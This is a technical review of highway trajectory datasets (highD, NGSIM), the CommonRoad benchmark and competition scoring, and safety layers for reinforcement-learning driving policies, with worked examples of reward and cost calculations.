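Because the recordings cover only a short stretch of road, they can also leave out why drivers acted as they did. Wang and Gao compared 10,127 lane changes at the most-filmed site. Five seconds after the change, drivers in one direction were on average 0.50 m/s faster than just before it, while drivers in the other direction were 0.39 m/s slower. People who change lanes by choice usually do so to go faster, so Wang and Gao suspect that some of the drivers who slowed down were heading for an exit outside the frame. When they excluded moves to the right, the average loss shrank to 0.01 m/s. They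 could not check a map because the exact locations are undisclosed. If they are right, a policy that learns from these drivers will be trained on examples of slowing down without the data that explains them.

### Why its makers preferred highD to NGSIM

Before highD, the largest public collection of vehicle trajectories was NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), which the US Department of Transportation collected in 2005 and 2006 with cameras on tall buildings. Krajewski and colleagues compared highD with NGSIM's two highway sites, in Emeryville and Los Angeles. The average speeds below are calculated from their figures for distance and driving time.

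| | NGSIM highways | highD |
|---|---|---|
| Recording time | 1.5 hours | 16.5 hours |
| Sites | 2 | 6 |
| Lanes per direction | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| Vehicles | 9,206 | 110,000 |
| Distance driven | 5,071 km | 45,000 km |
| Driving time | 174 hours | 447 hours |
| Average speed | 29 km/h | 101 km/h |
| Lane changes per vehicle | 0.45 | 0.10 |

NGSIM contains mostly congested traffic. No vehicle in it averaged more than 75 km/h, although the limit was 105 km/h, so it can't be used to test how a planner handles fast traffic. But its higher rate of lane changes is an advantage for testing lane changes in dense traffic.

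Krajewski and colleagues' stronger objection is that NGSIM contains many tracking errors. Its software combined footage from seven or eight tilted cameras at each site, and many errors occur where one camera's view ends and the next begins. The software sometimes put two cars driving side by side into the same lane, which makes overtaking look like a collision. *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* (2020) reports that in part of the data, more than 11 percent of accelerations exceeded 3 m/s² in either direction. One driver appeared to switch between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. A planner that follows such a car in a test may fail because of a tracking error.

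In *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, Coifman and Li (2017) call NGSIM the de facto standard in traffic flow research. Its errors were hard to see because a vehicle's position can be wrong by a metre without looking odd on a plot of a 100 m trajectory. To make such errors visible, Coifman and Li (2022), in *A New Method for Validating and Generating Vehicle Trajectories*, took one column of pixels along the lane from each video frame, placed the columns side by side, and shifted each by the vehicle's reported distance travelled. If the trajectory is correct, the vehicle appears as a flat stripe. One truck's stripe wandered, and its reported position was off by between −1.2 m and +7.3 m within 80 m of road. Hundreds of studies had used NGSIM by then, and Coifman and Li write that such errors had largely gone unnoticed.

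### How accurate highD is

Krajewski and colleagues report a mean position error of under 3 cm in each direction, measured against boxes that people had drawn on the video images. The network therefore agrees closely with a person looking at the same picture, but both could be wrong about where the car was on the road, because an error in the picture's scale or perspective would affect both. RWTH Aachen University's *highD Dataset* page gives a more cautious figure, typically less than 10 cm.

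Perspective can shift a vehicle's apparent position by much more than 3 cm. From a camera at height H, the top of an object of height h appears displaced outwards by h × R / H, where R is the object's distance from the point directly below the camera. If a drone 200 m up films a truck 4 m high and 100 m from that point, the truck's roof appears 2 m too far out. Krajewski and colleagues placed the drone beside the road to keep this distortion small, but a vehicle at the end of a 420 m stretch is still far from the point below the drone.

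A direct check needs a car that records its own position. *Vehicle Position Estimation with Aerial Imagery from Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Kruber, Sánchez Morales and colleagues, 2020) used one with satellite positioning accurate to about 1 cm. The team filmed it on a test track from heights of up to 100 m and corrected for perspective. The mean error was about 20 cm, even though each pixel covered less ground than in highD. A companion study, *Accuracy Characterization of the Vehicle State Estimation from Aerial Imagery* (Sánchez Morales, Kruber and colleagues, 2020), calculated that a one-pixel error in placing the reference points that set the picture's scale can shorten a distance of 100 m by 13 cm. Neither study tested highD's own recordings or software, but the results suggest that 3 cm is an optimistic estimate of its true error.

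An error of 20 cm hardly matters when the gap is 20 m, but errors in speed can matter more. Berghaus, Lamberty and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle trajectory dataset from drone videos including off-ramp and congested traffic*, filmed another German highway and compared their drone data with a smartphone in a van that drove past eight times. The speeds typically differed by 0.45 m/s. If a car 20 m behind another is closing at 1 m/s, its time to collision is 20 s, but an error of 0.45 m/s in the closing speed could make that anything from 14 to 36 s. Smoothing had also flattened the sideways acceleration during lane changes, which stood out in the smartphone's data. A policy trained to copy such trajectories would learn gentler lane changes than people make. Because the drone flew at 500 m, each pixel covered more ground than in highD, so highD's errors may be smaller.

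Kruber and colleagues (2019) checked highD itself for values that should be rare or impossible. The data showed 62 vehicles rolling backwards at less than 1 km/h when they were standing still in stop-and-go traffic. The researchers discarded 75 tracks in all, fewer than one in a thousand. That is reassuring compared with NGSIM, but as Coifman and Li point out, a search for implausible values misses any error that still looks like reasonable driving.

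The check also showed that time to collision in highD can mislead anyone selecting dangerous scenarios. Kruber and colleagues looked at 36 tracks with a time to collision of 0.8 s or less. Seven had detection errors or a vehicle partly in the wrong lane, and the other 29 were lane changes. highD assigns a car to its old lane until its whole bounding box has crossed the line, so it may record a near-collision with a truck that the car has already steered clear of.

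highD also seems to contain too many trucks. Krajewski and colleagues report that trucks make up 23 percent of the vehicles, but the rounded counts in their paper imply 18 percent. Sensors in the road near one of the sites measured a share of 13.3 percent over all of 2017. Kruber and colleagues found that the time of day explains only part of the difference. Berghaus and colleagues, who had a smaller surplus of trucks in their own data, suspected that their software had labelled some cars as trucks. The same may have happened in highD, but the road sensors could also be wrong.

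Berghaus and colleagues note that researchers have no standard measure of quality for processed trajectories. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) gives an example of a more thorough check. It compares Waymo's data with data from separately filmed traffic. The researchers had measured the error in the second dataset by watching the video and noting when each vehicle passed fixed points on the road.

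### Removing a driver and letting the policy drive

A recording only shows what people did, so to test a planner on it, a researcher has to give the planner a vehicle and a task. *CommonRoad-RL* (Wang, Krasowski and Althoff, 2021) presents an open-source toolbox for this, which trains and tests policies on CommonRoad scenarios.

The highD recordings were cut into 3,000 scenarios of 40 s each. In each scenario, one vehicle was picked at random and deleted so that the policy could drive in its place. The vehicle's first recorded state became the policy's start, and its last became the goal. The other vehicles repeated their recorded motion.

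In an invented example, the chosen car enters the picture in the right-hand lane at 30 m/s, overtakes a truck, and leaves 14 s later in the left-hand lane. The policy starts in the same lane at the same speed and has to reach the same part of the left-hand lane in time, but it may change lanes earlier or later than the driver did. The original car is removed because the policy would otherwise start inside it and crash at once.

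An important advantage of this procedure over inventing tasks is that a person has already completed each one in the same traffic. If the trajectory is accurate and the simulated vehicle can move like the real one, a solution exists, so the policy can't have failed because the task was impossible. One weakness is that the car behind repeats its recorded braking and acceleration, which responded to the deleted driver. If the policy slows down more than that driver did, the car behind may run into it.

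Two papers that both report tests on "highD in CommonRoad" may have tested their policies on quite different tasks, because they may have converted the recordings differently. By default, CommonRoad's converter makes scenarios of at most 150 time steps, which is 6 s at highD's frame rate, while Wang and colleagues used 40 s. The converter can also keep the original vehicle in the scenario or use only every nth frame.

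### What the policy sees and does

In CommonRoad-RL, the researcher chooses the policy's observations from a list that includes the vehicle's own speed and steering angle, its distance from the lane markings, and the distance and time remaining to the goal. For other traffic, the policy can receive the distance and relative speed of up to six vehicles, the nearest ones ahead and behind in its own lane and the two adjacent lanes. It can instead receive readings from simulated beams that spread out in all directions and stop at the first vehicle they hit. With the six-vehicle version, the policy gets no information about a traffic jam forming ahead of the car in front. The readings are exact in both versions, and Wang and colleagues left uncertain observations for future work.

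A policy's actions can be continuous control values, such as acceleration, or discrete choices from a short list of jerks, where jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Wang and colleagues allowed jerks of −10, 0 or 10 m/s³ both lengthways and sideways, which makes nine combinations. In one time step of 0.04 s, a jerk of 10 m/s³ changes the acceleration by 0.4 m/s², so the policy needs 20 steps, or 0.8 s, to go from a steady speed to braking at 8 m/s².

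Vehicle models also vary in realism. The simplest is a point mass, which can accelerate in any direction, so it can slide sideways into the next lane without turning. The kinematic single-track model has one front and one rear wheel, like a bicycle, and has to steer to move sideways.

A run ends when the vehicle reaches the goal, hits another vehicle, leaves the road or runs out of time. Researchers can also end it when the vehicle comes within a calculated safe distance of the one in front.

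### Sparse and dense rewards

The sparse reward depends only on how the run ends. Wang and colleagues gave 50 points for reaching the goal, −50 for a collision, −20 for leaving the road and −10 for running out of time.

These numbers determine how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a policy can either stay behind a truck and run out of time or try to overtake, which ends in a crash with probability p and otherwise reaches the goal. Ignoring discounting, trying to overtake earns 50(1 − p) − 50p, or 50 − 100p, on average. This is more than the −10 for running out of time whenever p is below 0.6, so the best policy overtakes even when a crash is somewhat more likely than not. The example settings on the CommonRoad toolbox's own page, which also count as its "sparse reward", set the collision penalty at −100. Trying to overtake then earns 50 − 150p on average, and the best policy does so only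 if p is below 0.4.

A policy early in training has little to learn from a sparse reward, because when time runs out, a policy that almost reached the goal gets the same score as one that never left its lane. The dense reward adds feedback at every step. It gives 0.5 points for each metre the vehicle gets closer to the goal, and has terms for the distance to the vehicle in front and for staying in the middle of the lane. On a 400 m route, progress alone is worth about 200 points, four times as much as reaching the goal.

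The paper gives the term for following too closely as

r = −exp(c × gap / safe distance)

which applies only when the gap is smaller than the safe distance. The coefficient c is listed as 5. With a safe distance of 50 m, a gap of 45 m would then cost 90 points per step, and a gap of 5 m would cost less than 2. This is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues say they want, which is to penalise driving too close severely. With c at −5, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.6, which makes sense. The term for the middle of the lane has a similar problem, since its listed coefficient of 1 would reward the vehicle for straying. The software probably uses the opposite signs, but anyone who rebuilds the reward from the paper alone could end up training a very different driver.

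### Four agents, one algorithm

Wang and colleagues trained four agents with PPO, the baseline algorithm in Safety Gym. One used the sparse reward, continuous actions and a point mass. Each of the other three changed one of these settings.

The agent trained with the sparse reward reached the goal much more often than the one trained with the dense reward. It also crashed and left the road less often, though it ran out of time slightly more often. This is surprising because the dense reward should make learning easier. Wang and colleagues suggest that the dense reward is more sensitive to its coefficients and that the defaults were unsuitable. They did not tune the coefficients, so the result is weak evidence about dense rewards in general, but it does show that using the default values can make an algorithm look bad.

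The agent with discrete actions learned more slowly than the agent with continuous actions but did about as well after 1.5 million training steps, so stopping training early would have made continuous actions seem better.

The point mass did moderately better than the single-track model. It earned more reward, reached the goal more often and crashed less, though both left the road about equally often. Wang and colleagues think the point mass did better because it can dodge other vehicles more easily, and they warn that a real car might be unable to follow some of its paths. A lower collision rate can therefore come from an unrealistic vehicle model. The difference could also be partly chance, since they trained only one agent per setting.

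These experiments all used the same algorithm and recordings, yet the agents reached the goal in anywhere from 40 to 85 percent of scenarios. So if one paper reports 70 percent for an old algorithm and another reports 80 percent for a new one, the improvement may come from the reward or the vehicle model. Even two papers that both use a point mass and a sparse reward may differ in their collision penalties or in the length of the scenarios cut from the recordings.

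Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable if every algorithm gets the same settings, but which algorithm wins may still depend on those settings. An algorithm that does best when the vehicle is modeled as a point mass may not do best when the vehicle has to steer. CommonRoad-RL makes this easy to check, because its 60 adjustable parameters are in a configuration file, and Wang and colleagues published the files for their own experiments. A million training steps took them about 33 minutes on a 32-thread machine, so a researcher with similar equipment could rerun an older algorithm under new settings instead of copying its score from an earlier paper.

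## What a CommonRoad score measures

Papers on motion planning were hard to compare before highD existed. Althoff, Koschi and Manzinger (2017) explain in *CommonRoad* that describing an experiment precisely enough to repeat can take several pages, so most papers give only the main points. A reader might learn that a planner overtook a truck but not how sharply the simulated car could steer. Most authors whose planners minimised a weighted sum of costs did not publish the weights.

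*CommonRoad: Composable Benchmarks for Motion Planning on Roads* argues that nobody can reproduce a result without knowing the vehicle model (how the car moves), the cost function (how trajectories are ranked) and the scenario (the road, the other vehicles, the start and the goal). CommonRoad puts a collection of each online, gives every item a short name, and joins the names of the chosen items into a single identifier for the experiment. Researchers can also swap one component and keep the others, for instance to see how much harder a task gets with a more realistic vehicle model.

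### Decoding an identifier

The example in their paper is M-KS1:SM1:NGSIM_US101_0. Colons separate the vehicle model, the cost function and the scenario.

KS is the kinematic single-track model, and the 1 selects the vehicle parameters of a Ford Escort. M- marks a modified model. Here, the researchers removed the limit that engine power places on acceleration at higher speeds.

SM1 adds up six penalties over the drive, each a weight times the square of a quantity. The weight is 50 for acceleration, steering angle, steering rate and deviation from the direction of a reference path, 20 for deviation from a desired speed, and 1 for distance from the reference path.

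The scenario comes from NGSIM's recording of the US-101 highway between 7:50 and 8:05 am. The ego vehicle has to reach the leftmost lane between 5.5 and 6 seconds after the start.

Althoff and colleagues' planner solved this task at a cost of 56,900, which means little by itself. The leaderboard for *KS2:SM1:ZAM Urban 2 1:2020a* uses the same cost function for another scenario and a BMW, and its only listed solution costs 9.25. Costs are useful only for ranking solutions that share an identifier.

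Even a shared identifier doesn't fully specify how a result was produced. M- shows that a component is non-standard but not how it differs, so Althoff and colleagues ask authors to describe the change. The identifier also doesn't specify what information the planner has about other vehicles. In non-interactive scenarios, where the other vehicles follow fixed trajectories, CommonRoad gives the planner those trajectories in full. If the car ahead will brake in 3 s, a planner that uses the trajectories already has that information, while a planner on a real road has to predict it. Results from planners that use the trajectories and from planners that predict them could appear under the same identifier.

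Researchers still use the format. *CommonRoad-Game* (2026) presents a simulator that lets people drive among planner-controlled vehicles and saves their encounters as CommonRoad scenarios.

### What counts as a solution

In CommonRoad's annual competition, a trajectory gets a cost only if it meets four conditions (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025, *Results of the 2024 CommonRoad Motion Planning Competition for Autonomous Vehicles*). The ego vehicle must not collide with anything, the vehicle model must be able to follow the trajectory, the vehicle must stay on the road, and it must reach the goal. A program called the drivability checker tests the first three.

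The collision condition takes no account of fault. Unlike nuPlan, the competition rejects any trajectory on which the ego vehicle overlaps with an obstacle.

A trajectory counts as drivable if the kinematic single-track model could follow it with the parameters of a Ford Escort. The model limits the car's speed, steering angle and steering rate. It also limits total acceleration, because braking and cornering use the same grip:

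√(a_long² + a_lat²) ≤ a_max

Here a_long is the car's acceleration along its direction of travel and a_lat is its sideways acceleration. If a_max were 10 m/s², a car braking at 8 m/s² could accelerate sideways at no more than 6 m/s².

The kinematic model ignores tyre slip. Althoff and colleagues simulated a BMW 320i for one second in a left-hand curve at 15 m/s, using three models. The kinematic model turned most tightly, a single-track model with tyre slip turned a little wider, and a model with 29 state variables, which includes the suspension and each wheel's spin, turned wider still. Althoff and colleagues consider the kinematic model adequate when the car is not close to its physical limits. An emergency swerve may well be close to those limits, so a planner could pass the check with a manoeuvre that a real Escort could not complete.

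To stay on the road, the vehicle must remain within the mapped road network and off walkways and cycle paths. Huang and colleagues state this condition without including the direction of travel or the speed limit. A car that overtakes in the oncoming lane at 20 km/h over the limit could therefore pass, as long as it hits nothing and reaches its goal.

### The four terms of TR1

The competition scores the solutions that pass with a cost function called TR1. An independent jury chose the evaluation criteria, and lower costs are better:

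J = 0.01 ∫ j² dt + 22 ∫ s² dt + 8 ∫ e^(−0.2d) dt + 5 ∫ y² dt

The integrals run over the whole drive. Here j is the forward jerk, in m/s³, and s is the rate at which the steering angle changes, in radians per second; d is the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead and y is the distance from the centre of the lane, both in metres.

If a car follows another at 20 m for 10 s, the distance term comes to 8 × 10 × e⁻⁴, or about 1.5. The table gives this and other examples, each counting only one term.

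| What the car does | Cost |
|---|---|
| Follows at 20 m for 10 s | 1.5 |
| Follows at 5 m for 10 s | 29 |
| Drives half a metre off the lane centre for 10 s | 12.5 |
| Goes from steady speed to braking at 8 m/s² in 0.8 s | 0.8 |
| Turns its front wheels at 0.1 radians per second for 1 s | 0.2 |

TR1 therefore favours a car that stays in the middle of its lane and keeps well back from the one in front. The 0.8-point penalty for hard braking in the table is about the same as the penalty for a quarter of a second at a gap of 5 m, so a planner that brakes sharply to avoid tailgating soon scores better than one that tailgates.

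A lane change adds a lot to a TR1 score. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 m wide, the car moves sideways at a steady rate over 4 s, and y is always measured from the nearest lane centre. The lane term alone is then about 20. Following a truck at 5 m for seven seconds, or at 20 m for more than two minutes, would add as much. A planner that minimises TR1 will usually stay behind the truck unless it would then miss its goal.

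The distance term ignores speed, which is its most serious weakness as a measure of safety. A car in a traffic jam moving at 2 m/s, 5 m behind the next car, has a time headway of 2.5 s, and the term adds 2.9 points per second. A 10 m gap at 30 m/s is far more dangerous, with a headway of only 0.33 s, but the term adds just 1.1 points per second. That is slightly less than the penalty for driving half a metre off the lane centre with no other car in sight.

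Obstacles behind the ego vehicle don't affect the score unless there is a collision. A planner that cuts in and leaves 3 m to the car behind gets no penalty for that gap.

The organisers announced two more terms in the competition rules on CommonRoad's website, one for the speed limit and one for a safe distance to the vehicle ahead. The distance a car needs to stop safely depends on its speed, so the distance term could have corrected the weakness. Neither term appears in the formula that Huang and colleagues give for 2024, or in the identical one for the previous year in Kochdumper, Wang and colleagues' *Results of the 2023 CommonRoad Motion Planning Competition for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Both reports list efficiency and compliance with selected traffic rules among the things the competition evaluates, but TR1 has no term for travel time, and the closest it comes to a traffic rule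 is the term for staying in the middle of the lane.

Other cost functions in the collection lead to quite different driving. JB1 consists of travel time alone, so the best solution is the fastest one that passes the conditions. A low CommonRoad cost, reported without naming the cost function, could mean that the planner drove cautiously or as fast as possible.

Any weighted sum also lets a planner offset a dangerous gap with smooth steering. The planner in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) avoids this by ranking its requirements. It first minimises the violation of the most important one and uses the less important ones only to choose among the remaining trajectories. The evaluation covered 1,750 CommonRoad scenarios.

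### The 2023 winner against the 2024 winner

CommonRoad has held its competition since 2021. In the final round, the organisers use a server they control to run the teams' planners in scenarios the teams have not seen. The traffic comes from SUMO, a simulator in which other drivers react to the ego vehicle, so the planners receive only the current positions of other vehicles and have to predict where they will go.

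Huang and colleagues compared the 2023 and 2024 winners on 360 of these interactive scenarios, set in Aachen, Cologne and Dresden. Both planners are model-based, meaning they calculate a trajectory from explicit models of the vehicle and the traffic instead of learning from examples or rewards.

The 2023 winning planner, from Stony Brook University, first uses a simplified vehicle model to calculate every position and speed the car could reach. From these it finds the corridors between other vehicles that lead to the goal, and picks one that requires few lane changes and allows a speed close to the desired one. It then calculates a trajectory through this corridor that is feasible under the full vehicle model.

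The 2024 winner came from a team at four universities, and Huang and colleagues label it TUM-2024 after the Technical University of Munich. It generates many candidate trajectories for the next 3 s, discards those that are undrivable or lead to a collision, and picks the one with the lowest cost. It normally repeats this every 0.3 s. It predicts the motion of other vehicles by holding their current acceleration and rate of turn constant.

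At intersections without traffic signals, TUM-2024 uses game theory instead. It models three kinds of driver. The first pursues their own goal without considering anyone's reactions, the second assumes that everyone else is of the first kind, and the third assumes that everyone else is of the second kind. The planner starts with a probability for each kind and updates these probabilities after observing what the driver does.

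Both planners solved 131 of the 360 scenarios. TUM-2024 alone solved another 112, the Stony Brook planner alone solved 55, and neither solved the other 62. In total, TUM-2024 solved 68 percent and the Stony Brook planner solved 52 percent.

On the 131 scenarios that both solved, however, the Stony Brook planner had much lower TR1 costs:

| City | Scenarios solved by both | Mean cost, TUM-2024 | Mean cost, Stony Brook | Stony Brook lower by |
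|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aachen | 45 | 7.6 | 2.9 | 61% |
| Cologne | 65 | 6.8 | 3.3 | 52% |
| Dresden | 21 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 40% |

Huang and colleagues describe the difference as about 40 percent in all three cities, but their averages match that figure only for Dresden. Over all 131 scenarios, the averages are 6.9 and 3.2, a difference of 54 percent.

Which planner is better depends on how much a failure should count. Suppose each unsolved scenario adds a fixed cost F. TUM-2024's costs on the scenarios it solved add up to about 1,634, and it failed 117 times. The Stony Brook planner's costs add up to about 785, and it failed 174 times. The totals are equal when

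1,634 + 117F = 785 + 174F

which gives an F of about 15. TUM-2024 wins if a failure counts for more than that, and the Stony Brook planner wins if it counts for less. Five seconds at a gap of 5 m also cost about 15 points. A crash is surely worse than five seconds of tailgating, so TUM-2024 would be the better planner if all the failures were crashes.

The unsolved scenarios probably weren't all crashes, because a scenario also counts as unsolved if the car stops safely but short of its goal. Huang and colleagues do not break the failures down by cause, so we can't tell from these figures which planner crashed more often, which is the first thing someone interested in safety would want to know.

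According to CommonRoad's *Competition for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles 2021* (2021), the official winner was the planner with the most first places across all scenarios, a rule that doesn't use F. If only these two planners had competed under that rule, the Stony Brook planner would have needed the lower cost in at least 95 of the 131 shared scenarios to win. It may have managed that, but averages can't confirm it, because a few drives with very high costs can raise an average. TUM-2024's worst shared scenario in Aachen, for example, had a cost of 66.

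The share of scenarios a planner solves reflects its computing speed as well as its driving. Each planner had six hours and at most two processor cores for all 360 scenarios, or 60 s per scenario if it ran them one at a time. Scenarios that a slow planner doesn't reach count against it, even if it would have driven them perfectly. This penalty is reasonable because a planner that computes too slowly is no use in a real car.

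Huang and colleagues attribute TUM-2024's higher costs to its simple predictions, which may make it too cautious. This explanation is incomplete, because keeping further back lowers the distance term, and unnecessary braking adds little to the jerk term. The report gives only total costs, so it is unclear which of the four terms account for the difference. TUM-2024's costs may also be higher because it tries to obey two traffic rules that are not part of TR1. One requires a safe distance to the vehicle ahead, and the other forbids driving so slowly that it holds up traffic. A planner that accepts a higher TR1 cost to obey such rules may be the better driver.

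Five of the 2024 report's eight authors are the members of the winning team. Kochdumper, whose team won in 2023, was also the first author of that year's report. This overlap is less of a concern because all planners ran on the same machine under criteria from an outside jury, and the 2024 report states that the older planner had lower costs. A bigger problem is that the 2024 report contains no results for any other entrant that year, so readers can't tell how strong the competition was.

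### How far learned policies have taken part

Neither winner is a learned policy, and neither is FRENETIX, a 2023 entrant from the Technical University of Munich that samples trajectories much as TUM-2024 does. CommonRoad has offered its toolbox for reinforcement learning since 2021, but learned policies barely appear in the competition's published results. CommonRoad's *Announcement* page lists a 2025 edition, but no results from it seem to have appeared, and there is no sign of a 2026 edition.

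Outside the competition, *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two planners trained on nuPlan, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, on CommonRoad scenarios. The researchers first had Diffusion Planner produce a single plan at the start of each short stretch of traffic, while the other vehicles repeated their recorded motion. In 37 percent of cases, the plan led to a collision or took the vehicle off the road. When a conventional sampling-based planner supplied the plans instead, the researchers had to discard only 5 percent of cases.

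That comparison puts the learned planner at a disadvantage. It had to follow a single plan without correcting it, and most of its failures occurred on hand-crafted or simulated maps, which probably differ from its training data.

Zeng and colleagues also tested the planners in closed loop, with replanning ten times a second. They used 100 CommonRoad scenarios in which they had altered another vehicle's motion to create a danger that the ego vehicle could still avoid. Diffusion Planner failed in 13 percent of them (95 percent interval 8 to 20), Flow Planner in 18 percent (8 to 28) and a reactive reference planner in 8 percent (3 to 14). The reference planner's lead may not be real, because the intervals overlap and it ran in a different simulation framework. However, the selection of scenarios favoured Diffusion Planner, because the researchers had already removed every case in which its first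 plan failed.

Zeng and colleagues calculated these failure rates by counting collisions that were the planner's fault and departures from the road. They did not calculate the car's TR1 cost or require the car to reach a goal, so the rates are not CommonRoad scores. A learned policy could match the competition's winners on failure rate and still solve fewer scenarios.

Results on other benchmarks suggest that learned planners would not necessarily have won. *Mosaic* (2026) reports that learned planners score substantially higher on nuPlan when researchers add a rule-based component. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) built sixteen planners from textbook methods and tested them on HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop benchmark. Each one replaced only the planning part of the driving network UniAD and received the same information about the surroundings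 as UniAD's learned planner. Nine of the sixteen scored higher than the learned planner, and the best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. The best textbook planner completed the route in 31 of those runs, so in those 31 the learned planner was at fault, not the information it received.

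## The case for verifying each action instead of relying on test scores

A test score only measures how a policy behaves in the situations tested. If a highway policy takes 16 numbers as input, such as its own speed and the gaps around it, and each number could take only ten values, there would be 10¹⁶ combinations. A test set built from highD has at most a few thousand scenarios. A neural network can act well in all of those scenarios and still act badly in one that differs slightly. Advocates of formal verification therefore argue that a low collision rate can't rule out unsafe behaviour.

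It is very hard to prove that a network will act safely in every possible situation, but much easier to check one action in the car's current situation. The check requires only the vehicles' current positions and speeds and limits on what they can do next. A safety layer makes this check while the car drives. The check doesn't depend on how the policy chose the action, so it works even if nobody understands the network.

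Advocates of verifying each action still need benchmarks, but mainly to measure how much the guarantee reduces performance, for instance how often the car no longer reaches its goal in time.

### Predicting everything another driver could do

Many planners predict each vehicle's most likely motion and plan a path that avoids it, as TUM-2024 usually does. If the car ahead brakes unexpectedly, the prediction is wrong and the plan may end in a crash.

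Set-based prediction instead calculates every position that another vehicle could reach. Suppose the car ahead is driving at 30 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 10 m/s². After 1 s it will have travelled between 25 and 35 m, and after 2 s between 40 and 80 m. The ego vehicle has to stay clear of this whole range and of any neighbouring lane the other car could have entered by then.

Reachability analysis calculates all the states a system can reach. Exact sets are impossible to compute for realistic vehicle models, so the software computes sets that are slightly too large. It may therefore reject a safe action, but it won't accept an unsafe one as long as the assumed limits are right. The software can make the sets smaller by leaving out motions that traffic law forbids, such as driving backwards on a highway.

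### How the safety layer works

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, built a safety layer for highway driving. The policy can change to the left lane, change to the right lane or continue in its lane. The layer checks these options as follows:

1. A prediction program called SPOT calculates the areas that the surrounding vehicles could occupy at each moment.
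2. For each option, a conventional planner generates candidate trajectories of up to 2.7 s and discards those the car could not follow.
3. The layer appends a full braking manoeuvre to the end of the trajectory. The car never carries this out. It is there to check that the car could still stop safely afterwards.
4. If the ego vehicle would overlap with any predicted area at any time, the layer marks the option as unsafe.
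5. The policy chooses among the options that remain.
6. If none remain, a cruise controller takes over, which the researchers had already proved safe. It stays in the lane and keeps a safe distance.

Without the braking manoeuvre, the layer could accept a trajectory that is collision-free for 2.7 s but ends with the vehicle travelling at 30 m/s, 5 m behind a stationary truck.

Removing options before the policy chooses is called action masking. During training, the network gives each action i a score log yᵢ, the algorithm adds random noise gᵢ so that the policy tries different actions, and the car carries out the action with the highest total:

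a = argmaxᵢ (log yᵢ + gᵢ)

The mask sets the total of every unsafe action to minus infinity, so the policy can't choose it, however high the network's own score.

### Results on highD with and without the layer

Krasowski and colleagues split 5.1 hours of highD into scenarios of about 12.5 s and held out 20 percent for testing. As in CommonRoad-RL, the policy replaced a recorded driver. The researchers trained a feedforward network and an LSTM (a network with a memory of earlier observations), each with and without the layer. The collision rates exclude crashes caused by replayed cars.

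| Agent | Collided | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, without the layer | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| LSTM, without the layer | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Feedforward, with the layer | 0.0% | 75.4% |
| LSTM, with the layer | 0.0% | 87.5% |

The agents without the layer caused collisions in about 1 percent of scenarios. Each scenario lasts only 12.5 s, so at these rates they would cause a crash every 16 to 26 minutes. The agents with the layer caused no collisions in training or testing, but they reached the goal less often, by 22 percentage points for the feedforward network and 8 for the LSTM.

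Krasowski and colleagues then removed the layer and tested the agents that had trained with it. The feedforward agent collided in 27 percent of scenarios and the LSTM agent in 23 percent, many times more often than the agents that had never had a layer. The layer had blocked dangerous actions during training, so the agents never experienced the situations that lead to high penalties and had not learned to avoid them.

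The zero in the table therefore describes the policy and the layer together. If the layer failed on the road, the policy would drive much worse than one trained without protection.

The researchers also added the layer to agents trained without it. None of these agents collided, and they reached the goal in 87 percent of scenarios. For the feedforward network, this is 12 points better than when it was trained with the layer, so more than half of its loss in the table seems to come from its training rather than the restrictions during the test. The difference could be partly chance, since there was only one agent of each kind. But if training takes place in a simulator, where crashes are harmless, adding the layer afterwards looks like the better choice. The main advantage of training with the layer was that it needed one million steps instead of three million.

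### Correcting an action instead of blocking it

Masking works when the policy chooses from a short list. In *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, Wang (2022) built a layer for a policy that sets the car's acceleration and rate of turn directly. The policy can propose any values, and the layer replaces them with the closest safe ones.

What counts as safe depends on a control barrier function h, which is positive when the car is safe. For the car ahead, h is the amount by which the gap exceeds the safe distance. Every action has to satisfy

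dh/dt ≥ −γh

With Wang's default of γ = 3 per second, a margin of 10 m may shrink at up to 30 m/s, a margin of 1 m at up to 3 m/s, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all. The layer therefore hardly interferes when the margin is large and becomes stricter as it shrinks.

Wang also tried to stop the policy from relying on the layer by giving one agent a penalty during training that grew with the size of each correction. Wang tested the agents on highD and in SUMO, where the other drivers react.

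| Agent | highD: collided | highD: reached goal | SUMO: collided | SUMO: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 3.1% | 83.4% | 0.9% | 88.0% |
| Layer | 0% | 93.2% | 0% | 68.8% |
| Layer and penalty | 0% | 88.1% | 0% | 82.4% |
| Layer, removed for the test | 29.3% | 47.7% | 4.5% | 35.3% |
| Layer and penalty, removed for the test | 4.3% | 90.0% | 0.8% | 81.8% |

The agent trained without the penalty again became dangerous when Wang removed the layer, and in SUMO it also left the road in 34 percent of runs. The agent trained with the penalty drove about as safely without the layer as the agent that had never had one. The penalty therefore solves much of the problem seen in the 2020 experiment.

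The layer's effect on how often the agent reaches its goal is less clear. The agent with the layer reached the goal 10 percentage points more often than the agent without it on highD, but 19 points less often in SUMO. Wang's conclusion that the layer doesn't reduce goal-reaching therefore holds only for the recorded traffic. Wang trained one agent per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

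### Looking further ahead than one time step

Wang's layer checks one time step of 0.04 s, but a real planner has to plan further ahead, partly because computing a plan takes time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff extended the barrier method to horizons of up to 4 s and found that the ego vehicle caused more accidents as the horizon grew. The method assumes that the worst the car ahead can do is brake as hard as possible in its lane. This is reasonable for a fraction of a second, but within a second a car in the next lane can start to move over.

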